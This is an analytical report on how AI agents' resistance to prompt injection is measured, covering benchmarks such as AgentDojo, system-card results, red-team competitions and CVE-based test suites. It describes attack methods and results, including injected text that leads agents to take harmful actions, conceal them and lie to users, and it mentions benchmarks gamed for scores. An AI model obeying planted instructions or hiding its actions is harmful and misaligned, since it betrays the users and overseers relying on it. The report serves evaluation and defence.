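| Model | Version | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Leaderboard | 88.7% | 7.3% |
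| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UK rerun | 83.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | Leaderboard | 69.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | UK rerun | 68.8% | 31.4% |

GPT-4o was almost exactly as useful in both evaluations, but its attack success rate fell by 16 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since UK AISI gives a margin of error of only 1.5 points for the lower figure. Both evaluations used the May 2024 version of the model, so a change in the test is a more likely cause. UK AISI used later versions of the tasks and different software to run the agent. The workspace also went from 6 attacker goals to 14, which raised its share of the tests from 38% to about 59%. If GPT-4o resisted workspace attacks better than other attacks, that change alone would have lowered its overall attack success rate.

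A score such as "31% on AgentDojo" is incomplete without the task version and the attack used. The public UK version includes only one ready-made attack, a message presented as overriding the agent's earlier instructions. The US and UK institutes developed stronger attacks together but haven't released them, so an outsider who gets a low attack success rate has tested the agent only against the weaker public attack.

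### Results in developers' system cards

Developers now report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Some give much more detail than a single success rate. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated results by setting and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

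If attempts were independent, a single-attempt success rate of 17.8% would rise to 79% by the eighth attempt, but Anthropic's testers needed about 200 attempts to reach that rate. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and failed nearly every time in others. If a developer published only the single-attempt rate, readers couldn't work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

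Later cards report further progress. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that also runs competitions to collect attacks from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. But Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

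OpenAI also found that results depended on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections rarely worked on GPT-5.6 when typed directly into the chat, but worked more often when they arrived through tools or outside content. Results for these indirect attacks are more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent can safely read email.

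The cards are better for comparing one developer's successive models than for comparing developers, because each company chooses its own attacks, settings and number of attempts, and decides which evaluations to publish. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that protect its customers, so the results apply to the model rather than the finished product.

### What a benchmark gains and loses

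AgentDojo counts failures and gives every agent the same tests. If one agent fails 60 of them and another fails 30, the difference can't be because a researcher spent longer attacking the first. Other people can also rerun the tests, which is how UK AISI discovered the gap in GPT-4o's scores.

Controlled tests are less realistic than actual deployments. AgentDojo's workspace has no equivalent of Microsoft's filters or Atlas's limit on purchases. A real product may therefore be safer than its AgentDojo score suggests, or more dangerous because it connects to services that the benchmark leaves out. Most other benchmarks have the same limitation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and classified 34 as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works in an isolated, simplified setting. Only five used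 containers with more realistic software or live systems.

Li and colleagues argue that simpler test settings make agents look safer. On OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in containers, they behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity for harm. On ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The two benchmarks used different tasks and agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

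Another limitation is that a benchmark's designers usually write the attacks themselves, whereas tests rebuilt from published vulnerabilities start with a flaw that someone found in a real product. Debenedetti and colleagues chose their main attack because it had worked well in preliminary experiments. That was sensible, since a weak attack would have made every agent look safe, but it means that benchmark designers also choose attacks that are likely to succeed. Their success rate is therefore for a promising attack rather than an average one.

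Fixed attacks also understate the risk from attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they made it easy to add new attacks to their benchmark. But if every laboratory adds its own attacks, the laboratories' scores are no longer comparable. One solution is to report two rates, one for a fixed attack that everyone runs and another for the best attack testers could devise with a stated amount of effort.

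Benchmarks also become less informative over time. The InjecAgent benchmark gives a model a single piece of tool output containing an injection. In 2024, its attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in 24–47% of cases. When Li and colleagues ran 50 of its cases on twelve newer models, ten of the models resisted every attack, even with the benchmark's stronger attack setting. A test that nearly every model passes can't be used to distinguish a good agent from an excellent one. Developers may also train on published test items, deliberately or by collecting them from the web, so a better score doesn't always mean that a model is better at resisting unfamiliar attacks.

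### When the scoring is wrong

The scoring code can be wrong too. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent. The software planted the attacker's text only if a description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the test without the attack, gave no warning, and still counted the run as an attempted attack.

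A separate error made agents look more vulnerable than they were. The software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, without checking what the agent did with it. Suppose the user asks for a list of suppliers and the attacker wants their bank details. Both require a database query, so an agent that ignored the attacker could still be counted as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking the details of each action, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 attacks) to 1.2% (three).

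In the most extreme case, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% in the original benchmark to 0% in Shaw's corrected test, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases. This doesn't make the model safe, because with no successes in 43 attempts the true rate could still be about 8%, and Shaw warns that cruder or better-adapted attacks might succeed. The two tests also differ in more than scoring, since most of the attacks had not reached the model in the original test.

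Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten of Shaw's simple tool-use tasks, so Shaw described its security as unmeasurable rather than good. A tester should draw the same conclusion about an agent that fails like the one in run 8 of the worked example.

Shaw audited only one benchmark, so the audit can't show how common these errors are. Shaw also did not name the benchmark, so other researchers can't easily check the account against the original code. But the remedies are useful even if the errors are rare. Shaw's software won't start if an attack is in a place the agent will never read, and it saves a full record of every run. Others can use these records to find a scoring error and correct the result without running the agent again.

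Errors of this kind also occur outside safety tests. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks of agents' abilities and found 219 flaws. They obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

If several benchmarks all measured general safety, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to injections. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user, and ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which is no more agreement than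 they would expect from random rankings.

This result may depend on a mistake. In the published table, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 100% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, the least safe model on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues calculated these rates as one minus a score called "security". If that score already recorded successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the ranking. The mistake would be easy to make because UK AISI's documentation defines "security" as avoiding the attacker's goal, then describes it in brackets as the attack success rate.

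Li and colleagues regard the 100% rates as genuine. They argue that very capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the ranking was similar across most of AgentDojo's environments. But if the scores were reversed, they would be reversed in every environment, so the rankings would still match. The same three models also resisted every InjecAgent attack, which is hard to explain if they follow any instruction they read.

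Recalculating W from the rounded figures in the table, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. Only the original run records can show which direction is correct. Until someone checks them, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks disagree.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports results for 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges whether records of other agents' behaviour are safe. The models' rankings differed considerably across the three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, and nearly the worst on InjecAgent. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect low capability, because the benchmark measures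 how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and a weak agent completes less of any task.

This kind of disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because refusing a criminal user, ignoring a planted instruction and judging someone else's conduct are different skills. It would be a mistake to choose an agent for reading email because it had done well on AgentHarm.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples, based on their own early results. With seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge (a rank correlation of −0.64), which could plausibly have been explained by cautious models flagging harmless records as dangerous. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

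R-Judge's main score has a problem of its own. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct because that is the proportion of unsafe records in the set. Its F1 score would be

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

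Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Reporting separate results for safe and unsafe records would show that the program is useless.

### Common problems in published research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, looked for methodological problems in security research on language models more generally. They collected 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

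The second figure is more informative than the first. With nine pitfalls to look for, a reviewer will probably find at least one even in a good paper, and some are hard to avoid. For instance, researchers studying a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, so they can't rule out that it includes the test. They can still tell readers about the risk, but most did not.

Several of the common pitfalls also affect agent benchmarks, such as failing to identify the exact version of a model, or testing one model and drawing conclusions about others. In experiments, Evertz and colleagues found that different versions of a model differed in how well they resisted attempts to break their safety rules. They also found that when they let 20% of the test data into a model's training, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

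The 72 papers include work on finding and repairing software flaws as well as on attacking language models, so the figures are not error rates for agent-safety benchmarks. The survey by Li and colleagues is closer to that subject. Of its 45 entries (the 40 benchmarks and five related resources), 26 did not report the number of tasks or tools. The survey also found no benchmark whose results anyone had checked against records of real incidents, so it is unclear whether a lower score means less harm. Li and colleagues recommend that designers report repeated runs with confidence intervals, how often agents refuse harmless tasks, and how serious each failure is. Most current benchmarks give the same mark to an agent that sends one unnecessary notification and an agent that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account.

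## Public hacking events and attack competitions

People who break into products for a living may be more inventive attackers than benchmark designers. An attack competition keeps a benchmark's fixed targets and scoring rules but lets outsiders write the attacks, often for prize money. The attacks run on the organiser's system, so the organiser can count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

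### Chatbots at DEF CON

At DEF CON in August 2023, visitors could attack language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations, about eight per person. One of the 20 challenges was to make a chatbot reveal a secret credit card number, according to KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* (2023).

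CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, and thought that building an industry around red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) would not be easy. A leaked card number, like a conference demonstration, shows only that a chatbot can fail. The organisers of the 2024 event asked participants for more than evidence that a failure was possible.

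The 2024 target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened its conversations for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes.

Participants had to find a conflict between OLMo's behaviour and its model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* quotes one claim from the card, that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single failure to refuse is compatible with that claim. If the true refusal rate were exactly 95%, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one failure. Four or more failures would be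 much stronger evidence against the claim, because they would occur only 1.6% of the time at that rate.

This reasoning fails if the participant tries many groups and reports only the worst. With 20 questions about each of 20 groups, there is a 27% chance that at least one group will produce four bad answers by luck. The organisers guarded against this by recording every prompt and answer, so reviewers could check what a participant had left out. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

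### How the OLMo reports were judged

Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, judged the reports on site. They asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether the problem contradicted the model card. Reports had to pass quicker checks before getting a full review. The judges returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure instead of a pattern.

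Many security specialists found this frustrating, since one working attack is normally enough to earn a bounty. So during the first day the panel added a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the smaller reward for jailbreaks. One security engineer objected to both rules at different times, but later documented broader failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments.

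The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote the CSET account, asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, and OLMo confidently summarised them. The first report contained eight prompts, with statistics on how often each worked, and the winner added 12 more after the reviewers asked for 20. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

Other documentation already ruled out that use, but the organisers had not given it to participants. They had also deliberately made the model card's claims too ambitious to be true. The event produced useful corrections to the model card, but the number of flaws is therefore a poor basis for comparing OLMo with a model whose card makes more modest claims.

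The most serious technical problem was in WildGuard's settings. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal as it should have. This made jailbreaks easier without the participants' knowledge. Many of their reports therefore reflected a fault in the event's set-up as well as any weakness in the models.

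The organisers had planned the event in three months and assembled it from four separate pieces of software. None of these let participants label answers as safe or unsafe, so participants had to describe their findings in free text and reviewers had to check them by hand. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* includes every request sent to OLMo during the event. To estimate the effect of the configuration error, a researcher could replay the successful prompts with WildGuard set correctly and count how many still worked.

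### From chatbots to agents

Gray Swan and UK AISI held a much larger competition in March and April 2025, this time against agents. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, with 62,000 successes (about 3.4%) and $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark built from the results, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The benchmark's rate is probably so much higher because its designers could choose from attacks that had already worked.

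Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios involving agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant controlled some text that the assistant would read, and used it to try to make the assistant post a one-star review while telling the user that it had posted five stars. Participants could see the whole conversation but not the name of the model.

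An attack had to pass two checks. A program first verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the attacker's goal. A language model then judged whether the agent had hidden the action or given the user a false explanation, depending on the scenario. Gray Swan removed the attacker's text from the transcript before giving it to the judge, which reduced the risk that the injection would affect the judge's verdict.

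The published success rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and concealed it, so they are much lower than the rates of harmful action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed its behavior in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, and its published rate is 0.5%, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

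Dziemian argues that concealed attacks are the most dangerous because nobody knows to respond. This makes sense for an attack that continues for weeks, but a warning helps little once the data has been stolen. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, Comet told the user about the theft only after sending the file. The competition would probably have counted that run as a failed attack.

### Success rates and transfer

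Every model failed at least once. The published rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four used in a pilot. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Against the two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded 1.0% and 1.3% of the time. Across all models, attacks worked most often on agents that used tools (4.8%), followed by those that operated a computer (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%).

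To build a benchmark, the organisers removed duplicates and kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks across the 41 scenarios. They reran each attack once on the original 13 models and two others, but left out the 230 computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Attacks it contributed to the benchmark | Success rate of the benchmark attacks |
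|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 211 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 44 | 2.5% |

The rates in the last column are higher because the benchmark contains only attacks that had worked on at least one model. They also depend on which models supplied the attacks. For example, a model might fall for 2% of the attacks taken from weak models and 50% of those taken from strong ones. Its overall rate would be about 2.8% if strong models supplied 1.6% of the benchmark, as Opus 4.5 did, and 26% if they supplied half.

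Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Dziemian concludes that an attacker who can break the most robust model can probably break the others too.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With only 44 attacks, a 50% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The attacks also come from the minority of scenarios in which Opus failed, and these may be the scenarios in which every model is easiest to attack. A fairer comparison would use only those scenarios and check whether attacks taken from weaker models still transferred less well.

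Some attacks were nearly universal. One participant's family of 63 almost identical submissions worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Such attacks may exploit weaknesses that the models share in how they follow instructions, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

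Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had beaten. For Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Selecting attacks that had succeeded once would produce this result even if the models hadn't changed, because some would have succeeded by luck. Suppose participants try 900 attacks that each work 5% of the time and 100 that each work 80% of the time. On average, 45 of the weak attacks and 80 of the strong ones would succeed. If the organisers reran those 125, only about 53% would succeed again. Running each attack ten times before adding it to the benchmark would let the organisers remove most of the lucky ones.

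### Who may see the attacks

Gray Swan published the parts of the test that would not help an attacker and restricted most of the rest. Dziemian describes the arrangement.

| Material | Public | Participating laboratories | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and scoring software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small sample of attacks, and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other attacks on open-weight models | No | Yes | Yes |
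| Attacks on a laboratory's own models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on other companies' closed models | No | No | Yes |

Gray Swan chose the 95 attacks because they had not worked on any closed model in the transfer test. It also withholds part of the data from the laboratories so that they can't inflate their scores by training their models on the whole benchmark.

An outsider can therefore run the scenarios on any available model, write new attacks and inspect the scoring code for errors like those Shaw found elsewhere. A company could also use the scenarios to compare its agent with and without a new defence. But an outsider cannot rerun the 2,679 attacks, check the transfer rates or recalculate the 0.5% and 8.5% from the original attempts.

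The 95 public attacks are a sample of attacks that closed models resisted, so a closed model's resistance to them is almost no evidence that it would resist the full set. A developer could truthfully advertise a 0% success rate on the public attacks even if many of the private ones worked on its model.

Other organisers have released more. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a dataset of defences and chats that the organisers published under a licence permitting almost any use. Participants had agreed beforehand that this might happen. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) also presents a dataset from a public prompt-injection challenge. By contrast, OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* calls the 2023 DEF CON conversations "semi-public".

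Full release makes it much easier to find mistakes, and it helps small developers and university researchers who have no agreement with Gray Swan. The case against it is stronger when the attacks work on products that people use every day. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so publishing them would have given criminals a set of tested attacks. Waiting until Anthropic retires Opus 4.5 would not fully solve this, because the attacks might still work on other companies' models.

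Giving independent evaluators restricted access would be better than either full release or the present arrangement. Evaluators could run the private attacks on Gray Swan's system and receive the scores and records without the attack text. CAISI and UK AISI can already do some independent checking, though CAISI says it will use the data mainly to advise on future competitions and improve its own measurements. A published rerun by either institute would be more useful to outsiders than knowing that the institutes have the data.

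### What prizes and logging do to the evidence

Prizes reward success, so participants concentrate on attacks and targets that look promising. But the organisers, unlike the audience of a conference talk, can see every failure. Gray Swan divided the number of successes by all the conversations that participants started, including those they never submitted for scoring, which removes the most obvious form of cherry-picking.

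The result still depends on who took part. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mainly describe what they could do. The success rate rises when participants reuse an attack that works and falls when they try unusual ideas. The 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore not the probability that a typical malicious email will hijack a Gemini product.

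The comparison between models is more reliable, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking and the more vulnerable models didn't attract more people. However, Anthropic and Gray Swan have commercial interests in the competition. Anthropic proposed it, and its models had the best results. Gray Swan sells attack testing and monitoring for agents, and Dziemian's article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Hiding the models' names protects against participants favouring one company, but the choice of scenarios could still be unrepresentative.

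A smaller challenge in 2026 shows how much the choice of scenario matters. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed. If Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% had applied, about 30 would have succeeded. But Opus 4.5 also resisted every attack in 24 of the competition's 37 scenarios, so a challenge with one scenario could easily produce no successes. Irarrázaval had also given the assistant explicit rules about what it must never do in response to an email.

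### Staged agents and real products

Gray Swan's targets were staged copies of agents, and a language model simulated parts of some scenarios. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, and usually disabled the models' step-by-step reasoning. Attackers could also see far more than they could when attacking a stranger's mailbox. The organisers therefore describe the success rates as an upper limit, but only for attacks that have one chance to mislead the agent. An attacker who can deceive the agent gradually over several messages might do better.

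Anthropic's tests suggest that these settings have large and inconsistent effects. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less often with reasoning on than off in coding tasks (7.0% against 17.4%), but more often in a browser (31.5% against 17.8%). In the browser test, 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, and none did with them.

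Mythos 5 had looked far safer on a benchmark from a later round of Gray Swan's competition. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2.6% chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. The browser test used different attacks, written by professional red-teamers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the browser. The gap between the results is still a good reason not to choose a browser agent based on a competition score alone.

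Gray Swan is moving closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Reflection is sponsoring the bounty with other laboratories and calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Attacks on these harnesses should test the products better than attacks on staged conversations, but they won't cover each customer's permissions and connected accounts.

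### How quickly the attacks age

The benchmark from the 2025 competition remained useful for about a year. At first, attacks on it succeeded nearly every time. By April 2026, a single attempt against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. TechFeed, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic switched to a newer benchmark with 1,130 attacks because its models had almost reached the best possible score on the old one.

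Part of this improvement may come from training on the attacks themselves. Gray Swan gives laboratories data to train defences, which is good for users but makes the old attacks less useful as a test. Sharing the data may also favour participating laboratories in later comparisons, since other companies have not had the same chance to train on it.

The opposite bias affects models that were targets in the competition. The benchmark includes attacks that participants developed against those models, so it is harder for them than for a later model. Anthropic notes in its Sonnet 5 results that the older Sonnet 4.6's score is not directly comparable because that model was a target in the round that supplied the attacks.

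New attacks are a better test of whether a model has improved. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty with 11 new scenarios, in which 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6. Participants attacked both models under the same rules without knowing which was which, so this is good evidence of progress. The comparison with other companies' models is weaker because Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, while the others ran in their normal configurations, which may have included safeguards.

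Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in July and August 2026, according to Reflection. Each round brings new attacks and can also bring different scenarios and more experienced participants, so a fall in the attack success rate from 3% to 2% between rounds could have several causes. Including the same older model, unchanged, in every round would help narrow them down. If attacks succeeded more often on that model but less often on the latest models, the attackers would have improved and the new models would have improved faster.

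## Tests rebuilt from published vulnerabilities

Organisers of attack competitions invent the scenario and let participants write the attacks. An evaluator can also start from a flaw already found in a real program, restore the version that had it, attack it again and use a separate program to check whether the attack worked. Such a test is based on a flaw that actually existed rather than a danger its designers imagined. But evaluators can rebuild only software they can obtain, which rules out most of the products in the conference demonstrations.

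### From a report to a test

In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) used Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, to illustrate their framework for turning published vulnerabilities (CVEs) into tests. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet traffic, and the flaw let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory. Heartbleed is a convenient example because it is well known and developers fixed it long ago.

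The evaluator first selects a report and notes the affected versions, the conditions for the attack and the first fixed version. For Heartbleed, the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL was 1.0.1f, and the fix came in 1.0.1g. Nguyen and colleagues restored version 1.0.1e from an archive of old software packages. They then recorded the exact setup in a short text file, so that a computer can rebuild the same three virtual machines for a server, an ordinary user and an attacker years later.

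The evaluator must also define the harmful outcome. In this test, the user sends the server a secret number, and the attack succeeds if that number appears in a file on the attacker's machine. A script runs a public exploit and checks the file, so a reviewer can confirm the result without understanding how the exploit works.

A test can be unreliable if it checks carelessly whether an exploit worked. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for a flaw that crashes sqlparse, a library for reading database queries. The first version only searched the output for the error's name, which any program could print. The corrected version confirmed that the vulnerable release was installed and that the error came from inside the library. For a flaw that let strangers delete data from Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications,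 the check put a record into a real database, ran the exploit and then looked to see whether the record was still there.

### AgentXploit-Bench

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built the main collection of this kind for AI agents, AgentXploit-Bench, which has 72 cases from 12 open-source agents and agent frameworks. They gathered CVEs and public security issues from 2023 to 2025, used a language model to narrow the list, and checked every remaining case by hand against the code and the running program.

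Each case had to meet three criteria. The flaw had to allow concrete harm, such as running commands or sending out private data. The vulnerable version had to run without proprietary infrastructure. An outside program had to be able to check the harm by a fixed rule, for example by inspecting a protected file, a database or an outgoing request. The attacker cannot read this protected evidence, so it cannot declare its own success. Liang and colleagues also ran a known exploit against each case before including it.

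| Project | Cases | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT_Academic | 22 | 30.6% |
| OpenClaw | 10 | 13.9% |
| AgentScope | 9 | 12.5% |
| LangChain | 8 | 11.1% |
| LobeChat | 8 | 11.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 4 | 5.6% |
| AutoGPT | 3 | 4.2% |
| DB-GPT, GPT-Researcher, MetaGPT | 2 each | 2.8% each |
| OpenHands, RAGFlow | 1 each | 1.4% each |

Nearly a third of the cases come from GPT_Academic, an assistant for reading and writing academic papers. The counts don't show whether this is because it has more flaws than the others, because people have reported its flaws more thoroughly, or because it is easy to install.

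The imbalance affects scores. Liang and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a baseline attacker, and in one run it exploited 14 of the 22 GPT_Academic cases (64%) but only 14 of the other 50 (28%), or 39% overall. If the benchmark had included two GPT_Academic cases instead of 22, the same success rates within each group would have given about 29% overall. Liang and colleagues report results with and without that project.

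In 59 of the cases, the attacker supplies the input directly, for instance through a programming interface. In the other 13, the agent reads it later in something such as a document. Only these 13 resemble the demonstrations in which an email or web page hijacked an assistant, and with so few, a single case changes their success rate by 7.7 percentage points. Some of the 13 may still depend on an ordinary programming error rather than a misled model, because the cases are divided only by where the input enters. The benchmark as a whole includes many familiar software flaws, such as letting an outsider read files beyond the permitted folder.

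### Attacks on agents and attacks by agents

Liang and colleagues included only vulnerable programs in AgentXploit-Bench. The 39% for Codex therefore measures how often it found and exploited a flaw, not the share of agents that are open to attack.

Benchmarks about agents and security can vary the target, the attacker or the defender, and a higher success rate means something different in each case.

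| What the evaluator varies | What stays fixed | What a higher success rate means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent under attack | The attacks | The agent is easier to hijack | AgentDojo |
| The model that attacks | The vulnerable software | The model is a better attacker | AgentXploit-Bench |
| The model that repairs | The vulnerable software and the exploits | The model is a better defender | CWE-bench |

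*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as attackers. It gives them 13 Android applications and checks for 495 signs of a successful attack. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered at least one sign in 53.8% of the applications when it attacked through a malicious app and in 16.7% when it attacked remotely. These figures are evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do to other software, but they don't show whether a malicious email could hijack an assistant that runs on it. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents as defenders, with 250 tasks in which they must find and repair flaws in real codebases. A repair passes only if it blocks the exploits and the software still works, so an agent can't succeed by deleting the vulnerable feature.

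An evaluator could also use the 13 indirect cases in AgentXploit-Bench to study the safety of agents, by running each known exploit unchanged while swapping the model inside the agent or adding a defence. A model hosted by a vendor could still change, which matters little for a file-reading bug but a great deal for an incident that depended on a model's decision.

### Why hosted products drop out

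The second criterion for AgentXploit-Bench excludes products that exist only on a vendor's servers. An evaluator can't download last year's Microsoft 365 Copilot, and today's version has the fixes. The benchmark's 12 projects include none of the six products in Bargury's 2025 newsletter and none of the five browsers that Zenity attacked with PleaseFix. They include only one of the six products that Rehberger covered most during the Month of AI Bugs, OpenHands, which has one case.

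Other collections have similar gaps. Ullah and colleagues used only CVEs in software with public source code. *ReproBench* (2026), a test built from flaws in internet-connected devices, selected 30 of 696 CVEs. For each one, the device's software had to be obtainable and public accounts of the flaw had to be detailed enough.

Results from AgentXploit-Bench are weak evidence about hosted assistants. Like AgentDojo, it could overstate or understate their risk, because they may have stronger filters but also access to more sensitive data.

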